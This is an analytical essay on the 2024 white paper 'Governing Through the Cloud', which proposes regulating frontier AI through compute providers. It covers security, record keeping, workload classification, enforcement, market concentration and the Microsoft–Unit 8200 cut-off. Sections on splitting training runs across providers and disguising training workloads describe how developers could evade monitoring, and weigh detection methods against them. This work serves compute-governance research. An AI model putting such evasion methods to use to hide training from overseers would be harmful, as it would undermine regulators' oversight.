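# "Governing Through the Cloud" (Heim, Fist, Egan et al., 2024) and the case for regulating AI through compute providers

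## What does the paper propose that compute providers should do?

The 2024 white paper *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes regulating the most powerful AI systems through the companies that own the computers they run on. Firms that supply computing power on a large scale would have their own legal duties to guard AI systems against theft, keep records of who uses their machines, check what those customers are doing and, in some cases, cut them off.

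When Heim and colleagues published the paper on 13 March 2024, governments had started to write rules for AI developers but had few ways to check whether developers followed them. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, and in the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their largest training runs. "Governing Through the Cloud" objected that neither text set up practical means for random inspections or for gathering evidence. Regulators relied largely on what AI companies reported about themselves, and the companies had growing incentives to obscure the results. Compute providers already know who is using their computers, how many and for how long, because they need this information for billing.

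### Compute and the firms that supply it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. A model learns from a large dataset during training, then answers users' requests in a process called inference. Both require enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions, called operations. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are chips designed for this arithmetic, and developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of them inside a data center. Building such a facility costs so much that many developers rent one instead. In this arrangement, called Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the provider owns and maintains the hardware, and the customer runs its own software on it remotely. The biggest data center owners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

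Heim and colleagues use the term "compute provider" instead of "cloud company" to include firms like Meta, which mostly supply compute to their own AI teams. Otherwise a developer could escape the rules by calling its usage internal. They exclude services that only give access to a ready-made model.

"Governing Through the Cloud" targets frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. It identifies the relevant customers with a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for a training run, enough to occupy tens of thousands of H100s for about three months. Very few customers use anywhere near that much, so the scheme would exempt nearly everyone who rents a server. This narrow scope is also the paper's first answer to privacy concerns, since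 the customers it covers are large corporations.

The scheme's high compute threshold misses some specialised models that need little compute but already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Heim et al. accept this limitation and present the scheme as a complement to rules on developers. They describe it as a conceptual model, not a policy ready for adoption, and leave most of the international law unexamined.

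### Borrowing from banks and airlines

"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes that compute providers become regulatory intermediaries for frontier AI, meaning private firms that do part of a regulator's work. Governments often use private firms this way. Airlines must maintain a security plan, keep passenger records, verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit flows of money. One compute provider typically serves several AI firms, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few companies. Providers can also sort customers by how much compute they use before anyone examines them more closely.

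Egan and Heim had made part of this case five months earlier in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which proposed that the US government extend banks' Know-Your-Customer (KYC) duty to compute providers. Above a threshold, set at first around the compute used to train models like GPT-4, a provider would have to identify the customer and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), ask what the compute was for, keep records, and report customers that matched a government profile of high risk. The government could also require the provider to deny access. Their immediate worry was a gap in US export controls that let Chinese companies rent time on advanced chips they could not buy. But they also saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment, whereas an exported chip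 can't be recalled.

The 2024 paper keeps all of this and makes security a separate duty. Much of its new work is on the technical signs a provider could use to tell what a customer is doing.

The history of banking regulation also suggests that intermediaries may ignore rules that regulators don't enforce. Egan and Heim note that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, but they expect a compute scheme to be far less burdensome because it would cover so few customers.

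The analogy is weakest where it assumes that compute providers can see as much of their customers' activity as banks can. A bank can see each transfer it handles, but a compute provider normally promises not to look at the code and data on its machines, so it can tell that a customer is using them heavily but not what the customer is making.

### Security

"Governing Through the Cloud" first proposes that compute providers protect the AI systems they host. This includes physical security (locks, guards, cameras), infrastructure security (up-to-date firmware, restricted staff access, separation between customers) and network security (such as firewalls). Customers remain responsible for their own software, employees and passwords, so a customer's carelessness can compromise a system even if the provider has done its part.

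In this role, providers would send no customer information to the regulator. A government would set a security standard and check that providers met it, much as US law already requires data centers that handle health records or defense data to take precautions. The paper's leading example of a threat is the theft of model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

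"Governing Through the Cloud" rated the protection as likely sufficient against opportunistic attackers, provided that the customer also follows good practice, but almost certainly inadequate against expert, well-resourced attackers such as state-backed hacking groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly reported that security varied across the industry and that research indicated AI data centers might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

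Better security designs now exist, but the facilities they describe still have to be built. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew on 21 experts and found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. It also noted that weights run to terabytes, which helps defenders because files that large are hard to smuggle out unnoticed. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since published the first revision of a standard aimed at attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out an architecture for purpose-built facilities at the same security level, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Of the four roles, security is the least politically difficult, but it also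 has the widest gap between what providers are supposed to do and what they can do against the attackers who matter most.

### Record keeping and verification

Record keeping would require little new work from providers, which already store customer details, hardware orders and hours of use for billing and maintenance. Under the proposal, they would organise the relevant records and keep them for long enough to be useful. The regulator might receive anonymised totals showing how national demand for compute is developing, and could obtain a particular customer's records through a warrant or another legal power. If an AI system malfunctioned and caused serious harm, investigators could use the provider's records to trace who developed and deployed it, even if the developer had kept poor records or none.

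Verification means actively checking a claim. Heim and colleagues imagine a customer who claims to be training several small models that fall below the threshold, rather than one large model that would exceed it. The provider compares this claim with the pattern of hardware use, without reading the customer's code. If the two don't match, the provider can ask for an explanation, as a bank does about an unusual transfer, and refer the case to the regulator. Heim and colleagues think spot checks may be enough for less risky activities, but would consider continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

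A provider that only keeps records may hold proof of a violation for years without noticing it. Verification is supposed to catch such violations.

"Governing Through the Cloud" treats reporting to government as separate from keeping records and running checks. A provider can do both while telling the government nothing until it finds a violation or receives a lawful demand. Lawmakers might require automatic reports of some events, such as very large training runs. That choice determines how much the government learns about companies that have done nothing wrong, and a country could adopt the rest of the scheme while keeping automatic reports to a minimum.

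### Enforcement

The provider's last role is to withhold compute. In the simplest version, the provider supplies no compute for training a model above the threshold until the developer shows that it has notified the government or obtained an approval. If a customer is already using its compute, the provider could slow the customer's access, stop a single workload (a computing task, such as one training run) or close the account. The provider would either report the violation to the regulator or carry out the regulator's own ruling, such as the denial of a licence.

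Heim and colleagues distinguish enforcement from verification, although the two work best together. A provider might act on police intelligence that its own checks could never have produced. A violation that a provider discovers might also lead to a court case without the customer losing access. Providers can enforce their own terms of service without waiting for a law.

"Governing Through the Cloud" considers it highly feasible for providers to cut off a customer's account, since they control the hardware and already do this routinely. Providers cannot currently block a particular model unless they can see the customer's code or data, because they cannot otherwise tell one model from another. Confidential computing, a hardware protection that hides code and data from the provider but can prove chosen facts about them, might make such blocking possible with further development.

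This limit weakens one example in "Governing Through the Cloud", which suggests that a provider could disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. By the paper's own rating, the provider could not distinguish that system from whatever else the customer was running. Somebody would have to report it, and the provider would probably have to shut down the whole account, including every legitimate service on it. That is a drastic penalty for a company whose products depend on the account, and a provider might well hesitate to impose it on a suspicion.

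Legal authority was also missing. "Governing Through the Cloud" calls for formal rules on when a developer may have compute at a given scale, official channels between providers and regulators, a clear division of powers, and an appeals process. It also notes that a provider has little reason to enforce anything against its own AI division or a close partner. For those cases, it suggests outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and direct inspection by the regulator.

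### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft, a hyperscaler, used this power against a state customer in September 2025. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence arm.

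The Guardian prompted this by reporting on 6 August that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians, a use that Microsoft's terms of service prohibit. Microsoft had already investigated the ministry's conduct, interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, and announced in May that it had found no evidence of any breach of its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it could not see software running on customers' own servers or the ministry's work with other cloud companies. After The Guardian's article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

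According to Smith, the reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the customer's content. They found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including information on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith also acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

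This supports much of what Heim and colleagues claim. Ordinary business records were enough to justify action, and Microsoft could withdraw specified services without ending the rest of the contract. But Microsoft did not detect the violation itself. It presumably already had some of the revealing records in May, when its first review cleared the customer. It learned what to look for only from a newspaper. Headquarters may also not have known everything about the ministry's use of its systems. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough about that use.

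The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off. The Guardian's September report, which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, cited sources who put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press, in a story carried as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, that the cut-off had not damaged the military's operational capabilities. Microsoft would not tell the agency how it would stop the military from shifting the work to the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military holds.

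A frontier training run is probably harder to move than an archive of recordings, since few firms could offer tens of thousands of linked accelerators at short notice. But the case still shows that one provider's refusal to serve a customer achieves little when a rival will accept that customer and the two providers aren't required to share information.

No regulator took part, and Microsoft was enforcing its own contract. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that the affair proved private companies hold a "kill switch" over state programmes, and asks how well placed they are to decide when to use it. Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private firms, especially foreign ones, if such cut-offs become common. Microsoft let the ministry submit evidence that it had complied with the terms, according to the company's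 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, and has since promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts. Microsoft set these procedures itself and can change them. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote to the staff. Heim and colleagues would have public authorities set the rules for cut-offs in advance and give customers a way to appeal.

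## Is computing power concentrated enough for the proposal to work?

Refusing to serve a customer works best when few other providers can serve them. The proposal therefore depends on how many firms can supply compute at the scale frontier AI needs.

Heim and colleagues argue that economies of scale leave only a few compute providers, since firms that run many chips can run them more cheaply. With 2024 technology, training a large model also required many chips in one place. If each provider serves several developers, a regulator has only a handful of companies to supervise, far fewer than the number of banks that financial regulators oversee.

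### What the market figures measure

"Governing Through the Cloud" contains no market data of its own. Heim and colleagues cite "Richter (2024)", listed in their references as a chart on the statistics website Statista, for the claims that the industry has consolidated and that few providers could host a high-risk model. They also reuse a supply-chain diagram from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and others, and state in the caption that providers' market shares are concentrated.

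Coogan (2024) reposted the text that matches Richter's chart, which gives Amazon 31% of the worldwide cloud market in the last quarter of 2023, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%. These numbers come from a market research firm. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Gets its Mojo Back* (2024) puts the three companies' combined share at 67%. The market was concentrated, but one quarter's shares can't show that the industry had been consolidating for years or that economies of scale were the cause.

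The market share figures also measure general cloud revenue, which is a poor guide to who has AI accelerators. A retailer that keeps its customer database on Amazon's servers adds to Amazon's share without using an AI chip. Chips that a company keeps for its own use bring in no cloud revenue. Meta has no cloud business, yet the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google about a quarter. Google's share of cloud revenue at the time was 14%, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

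The three leaders' combined share of general cloud services has hardly changed. Synergy Research Group reclassified some of Microsoft's revenue in 2024, according to its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024), so the 67% is not comparable with later figures. The combined share was 61% in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). For the third quarter of 2026, Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, a total of 61%. Quarterly spending rose from $68 billion to $168 billion over those three years.

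Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch pieced together the estimates in *AI Chip Owners* from company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out chips smuggled into China. Even so, they support "Governing Through the Cloud" far better than the chart it cites does.

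### New clouds and spread-out customers

Even if the hyperscalers' market share is high and rising, the number of companies able to host a training run above a fixed threshold can grow. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, so such a run would have taken more than half of them. Two years later it had 1.7 million, and the run would have taken less than 4%. By then, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, and a company with 1% of those would have enough for three such runs at once.

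Many of the new candidates are "neoclouds", smaller and newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest, had almost no cloud revenue two years before it entered the top ten providers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also lists Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as major neoclouds and counts at least dozens more, though many are probably too small to matter here. Projects that governments outside the United States support but companies mostly own are another group, and they accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

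SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI, entered Synergy's cloud ranking in 2026 with 3% of the market, and Anthropic entered with 2%. Anthropic presumably earns most of its revenue by selling access to its models, a business that Heim and colleagues exclude from their definition of a compute provider. SpaceX, however, rents out data centers, including to Anthropic.

Developers have also spread their work among more providers. In 2024, "Governing Through the Cloud" described some leading AI firms as having exclusive partnerships with hyperscalers. OpenAI and Anthropic still own very little of the hardware they use, which supports the case for regulating their suppliers. But OpenAI now rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, equivalent to about 300,000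 H100s. Each provider serves several developers, as the argument requires, but none can see everything that OpenAI or Anthropic is doing. A regulator would have to combine records from four or five companies to learn how much compute either developer uses.

### Splitting a training run

A developer could avoid being reported by dividing a training run among several providers so that each handles an amount of computing below the threshold. Banks call this structuring when a customer breaks up a large transaction to avoid triggering a report. The developer would still have been breaking the law under Executive Order 14110, because its threshold applied to the whole run, but no single provider's records would have revealed the violation.

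Heim and colleagues think a well-placed threshold makes it impractical to split a training run among providers. They assume that the threshold is slightly above the compute used to train the largest current models and that each new generation needs about ten times as much compute as the last. A developer would then need more than ten providers with enough spare capacity, and would have to avoid detection by all of them.

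The number of providers needed to keep each one below the threshold depends on how far the training run exceeds it. A run ten times the threshold would need eleven providers, while a run three times the threshold would need only four, each supplying three-quarters of the threshold amount. Some real models are closer to the smaller run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok-3, released in February 2025, which could be split among five providers. Its more speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, which could be split between two.

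The claim is stronger for a developer trying to match the largest models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its median scenario that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold each year. If they had grown at that rate after Grok-3, the largest run a year later would have needed 22 providers. But a developer willing to stay a year or two behind the frontier needs far fewer providers.

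There is no reliable public count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, partly because developers often don't disclose their training compute. In Epoch's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have numerical estimates above that level, but the list ends in mid-2025 and has no estimate for several other leading models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected a median of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval from 12 to 38. Epoch projected around 30, with roughly 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

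A regulator could probably keep track of a few dozen models. But the argument about ten providers depends on 10^26 operations being slightly more than the largest models use, which is no longer true if these projections are even roughly right. Lawmakers could raise the threshold, which would make splitting harder for the newest models but exempt all models below it.

Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers monitor how fast a customer uses compute, as well as the total. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days averages about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. If a developer trains with one provider for a few weeks and then moves to the next, none of them sees the total cross the threshold, but each sees the full speed and can flag it. This doesn't help if the developer uses all the providers at once, because each then sees only part of the speed.

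To detect a developer that splits a run among several providers, the providers would have to share information, as Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. By comparing records, four providers might discover that their four medium-sized customers are really one large developer. Shell companies could hide the connection, so Egan and Heim suggest that a government team also conduct investigations and spot checks. "Governing Through the Cloud" calls for a technical system that would let providers exchange information without exposing customers' secrets, and warns that sharing such details between competitors may raise antitrust problems. The system would also have to include the neoclouds, or a developer could place part of the run with a provider outside it.

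Recent research has weakened the assumption that large-scale training needs all its chips in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that such training is feasible across separate sites and appears to favour evaders because it is hard to detect. Seferis and Fist (2025) argue, however, that runs split between providers are detectable. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that their argument relies on each provider recognising training on its own chips, so it fails if customers can disguise that training as something else.

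### When the provider and the developer are the same company

All of these checks assume that the provider wants to find violations, which is doubtful when it trains its own models. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division mostly run on their parent companies' hardware. Epoch's median estimates for December 2025 imply that these three used the equivalent of about 3.2 million H100s, out of 6.1 million used by all three together with OpenAI and Anthropic. So the developer's parent company would be doing the checking for roughly half of this compute.

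A similar problem arises when a cloud provider and an AI developer are close partners. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's financial ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, and warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". A large contract might create some of the same incentive without shared ownership. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year to use the Colossus data centers, and few suppliers would want to report a customer that large.

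The first proposed remedies are the inspections and whistleblower schemes already mentioned. Inspections are probably stronger, because a whistleblower scheme works only if someone inside knows about the violation and is willing to report it. But a regulator that inspects Google's data centers itself is no longer using an intermediary. It needs its own engineers and loses much of the saving that made the proposal attractive. A chip registry, in which companies report each sale and transfer of advanced chips, would let inspectors check the clusters a company declares against the chips it has bought.

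Heim and colleagues also suggest licensing compute providers, as governments license operators of critical infrastructure. A provider that broke the rules could lose its licence or its access to the newest chips. A government seems unlikely to revoke the licence of a hyperscaler that thousands of other businesses depend on, so the threat to withhold new chips may be more believable. The licence could also require a provider to be sufficiently independent of its customers.

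The last remedy in "Governing Through the Cloud" is to use antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. The paper notes that many industries restrict how a platform's owner may do business on it, and suggests that a similar rule might suit cloud computing. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI partnerships in January 2024. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have, for commercial reasons, become less dependent on any one provider. This reduces the conflict of interest, but it also makes it easier to hide a training run by splitting it among providers. Five competing suppliers would have less reason than an exclusive partner to keep quiet about a developer's work, but each would see only part of it.

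### Would the rules strengthen the largest providers?

Heim and colleagues give two different answers on how the rules would affect competition. In an early footnote, they expect the effect to be "limited and not broadly significant", because the rules would cover only providers with large-scale AI infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. They leave a fuller antitrust analysis to others. Near the end, they warn that the requirements could keep smaller firms out of the market and concentrate power further among hyperscalers.

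The two statements are compatible if they refer to different parts of the market. A small cloud company that hosts websites would be unaffected, but a neocloud that wanted a frontier developer as a customer would need stronger security, identity checks and tools for monitoring workloads. Many of these costs are about the same for five large customers as for fifty, so they would be a heavier burden for a newcomer than for Amazon. CoreWeave grew by supplying AI chips, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the kind of developers the scheme would cover. The footnote therefore understates the burden on the part of the market where new competitors have appeared.

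A regulator might also come to prefer a concentrated market, since every new provider is another company to supervise and share information with. To keep the market open, Heim and colleagues recommend clear rules and verification tools that smaller providers can use. They suggest that agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards and support open-source versions of the tools. Shared tools would spare a newcomer the cost of building its own monitoring system, but it would still have to pay for guards, secure facilities and staff to investigate what the system flags.

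## What can a provider learn without reading its customer's data?

The activity a monitoring system can flag depends on what the provider measures. "Governing Through the Cloud" lists the kinds of information a provider could use, and the table below arranges them from least to most intrusive.

| Information | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
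| Billing records: identity | Name, address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Often |
| Billing records: usage | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip measurements | How busy the processor and memory are | Some do | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
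| Code and data | Program, training data, settings | No | Unclear, depends on how the provider checks |

A provider knows how many chips a customer rents because it assigns the chips and charges for them, though the customer can lie about who they are. Measurements from the chips are harder to get, especially when the customer rents "bare metal", a machine with none of the provider's software on it.

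The evidence for what providers collect is fairly limited. Heim and colleagues drew on six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, along with published privacy policies and research from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. Six interviews can't show what dozens of neoclouds record, and no major provider publishes exactly how it measures usage for billing.

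### Counting operations

Billing records are enough for a first estimate of how much computing a customer has done. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and the basic sum is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. It is well below 100% in training because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

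"Governing Through the Cloud" estimates in a footnote that 10^26 operations need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. It assumes 34% utilisation but gives no peak speed. An H100 can do about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. At 34% utilisation, 60,000 of them would do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds), well over the threshold. About 38,000 would be enough for a 90-day run, and 60,000 would reach the threshold in just under 60 days.

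With this correction, a company with 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have hosted five such runs at once, rather than the three that the footnote implies.

It also widens a gap in Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That threshold is the combined peak of about 101,000 H100s. Clusters of 38,000 and 60,000 H100s peak at only 3.8 × 10^19 and 5.9 × 10^19, so a developer could carry out a reportable training run on a cluster that nobody had to report. A cluster just below the threshold could finish 10^26 operations in 34 days. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

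A provider that works only from its bills has to guess the utilisation. If it assumes 34% and the customer reaches 50%, it will estimate a run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations at 0.95 × 10^26 and miss it. Assuming 100% would avoid such misses, but it would also flag anyone who rents 13,000 H100s for 90 days. Hardware measurements narrow this range. Counters on the chips record the instructions carried out, and memory traffic and power draw also help, although power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

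Even a perfect count of a customer's operations only sets an upper limit on the size of any one workload. A customer that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations may have trained one large model, trained several small ones or run a chatbot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a register of what each chip has done, so that a data center can show it has too few chip-hours left over for a forbidden run, though someone still has to check that the entries are true.

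### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means identifying the kind of task a customer is running. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of accelerators busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Chips that answer users' requests have a more variable load.

The difference arises because the chips only process data during inference, whereas during training they also calculate how to adjust the model's weights after each batch and then update them. Calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much computation as processing the data.

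Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider might use these differences. The provider first lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be only a few configurations. It then runs or simulates known workloads on each configuration and records the measurements. It uses the measurements to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort workloads into categories, and tests the result. When a customer asks for the listed hardware, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the hardware is for. It uses the classifier to check the answer, and staff look into doubtful cases.

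As evidence that a provider can classify workloads without reading its customer's data, "Governing Through the Cloud" cites a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on more than 3,000 workloads across ten model architectures. The result comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald et al., 2022), which used 3,430 jobs from an MIT supercomputer. The classifier identified which neural network each job was running. It was not tested on distinguishing training from inference, because the data consisted of training jobs that researchers had run and labelled (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen et al., 2022). Each machine had two V100s, a much older chip than the H100.

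The 95% may also be too high. Weiss and colleagues seem to have split their data by chip rather than by job, so they may have tested the classifier on data from one chip after training it on data from another chip in the same job.

Heim and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about such studies. Researchers mostly ran the workloads, so the software and data were probably more uniform than in a commercial data center. The studies also covered few types and sizes of hardware. And even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

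Two studies from 2026 address the more relevant question of whether a chip is training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power draw, taken once a second. Its classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine chip models. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply cables of a single H200. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data.

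A meter on the power supply of a whole data center might also be enough to detect training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, that occurs during training. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. However, the test used simulated data, and other equipment with a similar power pattern can cause false alarms.

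These experiments were much smaller than frontier training runs. The largest tests in *Detecting Hidden ML Training* used eight chips, although training on several chips was easier to recognise than training on one because of the traffic between them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own answers, may be harder to classify because generating the answers is itself inference. Heim and colleagues rate classification as likely feasible for large-scale pre-training (the main training stage) and inference, but don't give the same rating to later refinement.

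### False alarms

Frontier training runs are so rare that even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 workloads, of which 20 are frontier runs, and its classifier mislabels 5% of the frontier runs and 5% of the other workloads. It flags 19 of the 20 frontier runs, but it also flags 499 of the other 9,980 workloads, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct.

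The newer results help only a little. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training*, the classifier identified 98.9% of undisguised training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At those rates, the same provider would get about 20 correct flags and 305 false ones.

Counting operations first helps much more. If only 100 of the 10,000 workloads are big enough to matter, the provider can ignore the rest. A classifier with a 5% error rate would then produce 19 correct flags and four false ones. Heim and colleagues include this step in their process by starting with hardware that could train a frontier model. The remaining workloads may be harder to classify, though, since a popular chatbot can use as many chips as a training run.

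Continuous monitoring also multiplies false alarms. A provider that checks a workload every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day for every innocent workload. Kimpson and colleagues also consider judging a whole day of readings together, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Whatever the method, a provider would do better to question a flagged customer than to report it straight away.

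### Disguised workloads

A customer that wants to avoid a reporting duty may try to disguise training as another kind of computing. Heim and colleagues expect such disguises to make training less efficient, and they think the loss may rule out many of them when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. They also call for adversarial testing, in which people try to fool a classifier before a provider relies on it.

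*Detecting Hidden ML Training* has since reported some of this testing. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the most difficult disguises when the classifier had not been trained on that kind, but it caught all of them after training on examples. New disguises may therefore work for a time, and providers would have to keep updating their classifiers. They would have to do this anyway, because ordinary changes in chips and algorithms also change the patterns.

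Disguising a training run does seem to make it much less efficient. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues found only one approach that evaded their detector. In small-scale training, it needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, and they estimate that a day of monitoring would still catch at least 87% of such runs.

The extra compute would show up in the customer's bills, and the customer can't disguise those. This helps a provider catch a customer that claims to be doing very little, but it helps less with a company like OpenAI, which has a good reason to use huge numbers of chips for inference and could hide a training run among them.

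*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more sceptical and expects that many verification methods will be hard to protect against deliberate evasion. It considers limiting the speed of connections between chips especially promising. Chips with slow connections can still run a model that answers text requests, but they can't efficiently train a large model together. A provider could offer such a cluster to customers who say they only need inference, though those customers would lose the option of switching their chips to training later.

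Detection also depends on who controls the measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp note that whoever controls a machine's software can forge its readings or replay old ones. An ordinary cloud customer usually lacks that control, but a company like Google controls the software in its own data centers. A regulator checking such a company would want an independent meter, which requires physical access to the site.

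### Proving facts about hidden code

A provider can't tell from these measurements which data a customer used or whether the customer tested its model for dangerous abilities. Confidential computing might let the customer prove such facts. The chip runs a program in a protected area that the provider can't see inside. It then takes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A regulator that recognises the fingerprint of an approved safety test can check the signature and trust the result without seeing the model.

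The H100 and data center processors from AMD and Intel already had this kind of protection when "Governing Through the Cloud" was published, but nobody had fully validated it for checking compliance in commercial conditions. One proposed method for proving what data went into a model still required the developer to show sensitive information to the verifier.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. They sell it to keep customers' data private, but its use as proof for regulators seems much less advanced. Saleh K. (2026) writes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips provide few readings an outsider can trust, and that resourceful users can modify the chips. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training*, trustworthy monitoring still needs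 a tamper-resistant way to read the chip, a signed channel to the verifier, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

Even a perfect proof covers only what happened inside the protected area. A developer could train one model there under the agreed rules and another elsewhere, so the regulator would still need compute accounting to find out what the developer's other chips were doing.

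### Privacy and the US Constitution

Lu argues that the US government can probably require providers to hand over usage records, but not to break into encrypted data. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine it generally doesn't protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 1979 to the phone numbers a person dials, which it distinguished from what the person says on the call. Lu compares compute purchases and usage logs to the dialled numbers.

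Encrypted training data is more like the phone conversation itself. The Supreme Court has also given greater protection to the contents of mobile phones and to location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to data in the cloud, so Lu's conclusion is a prediction.

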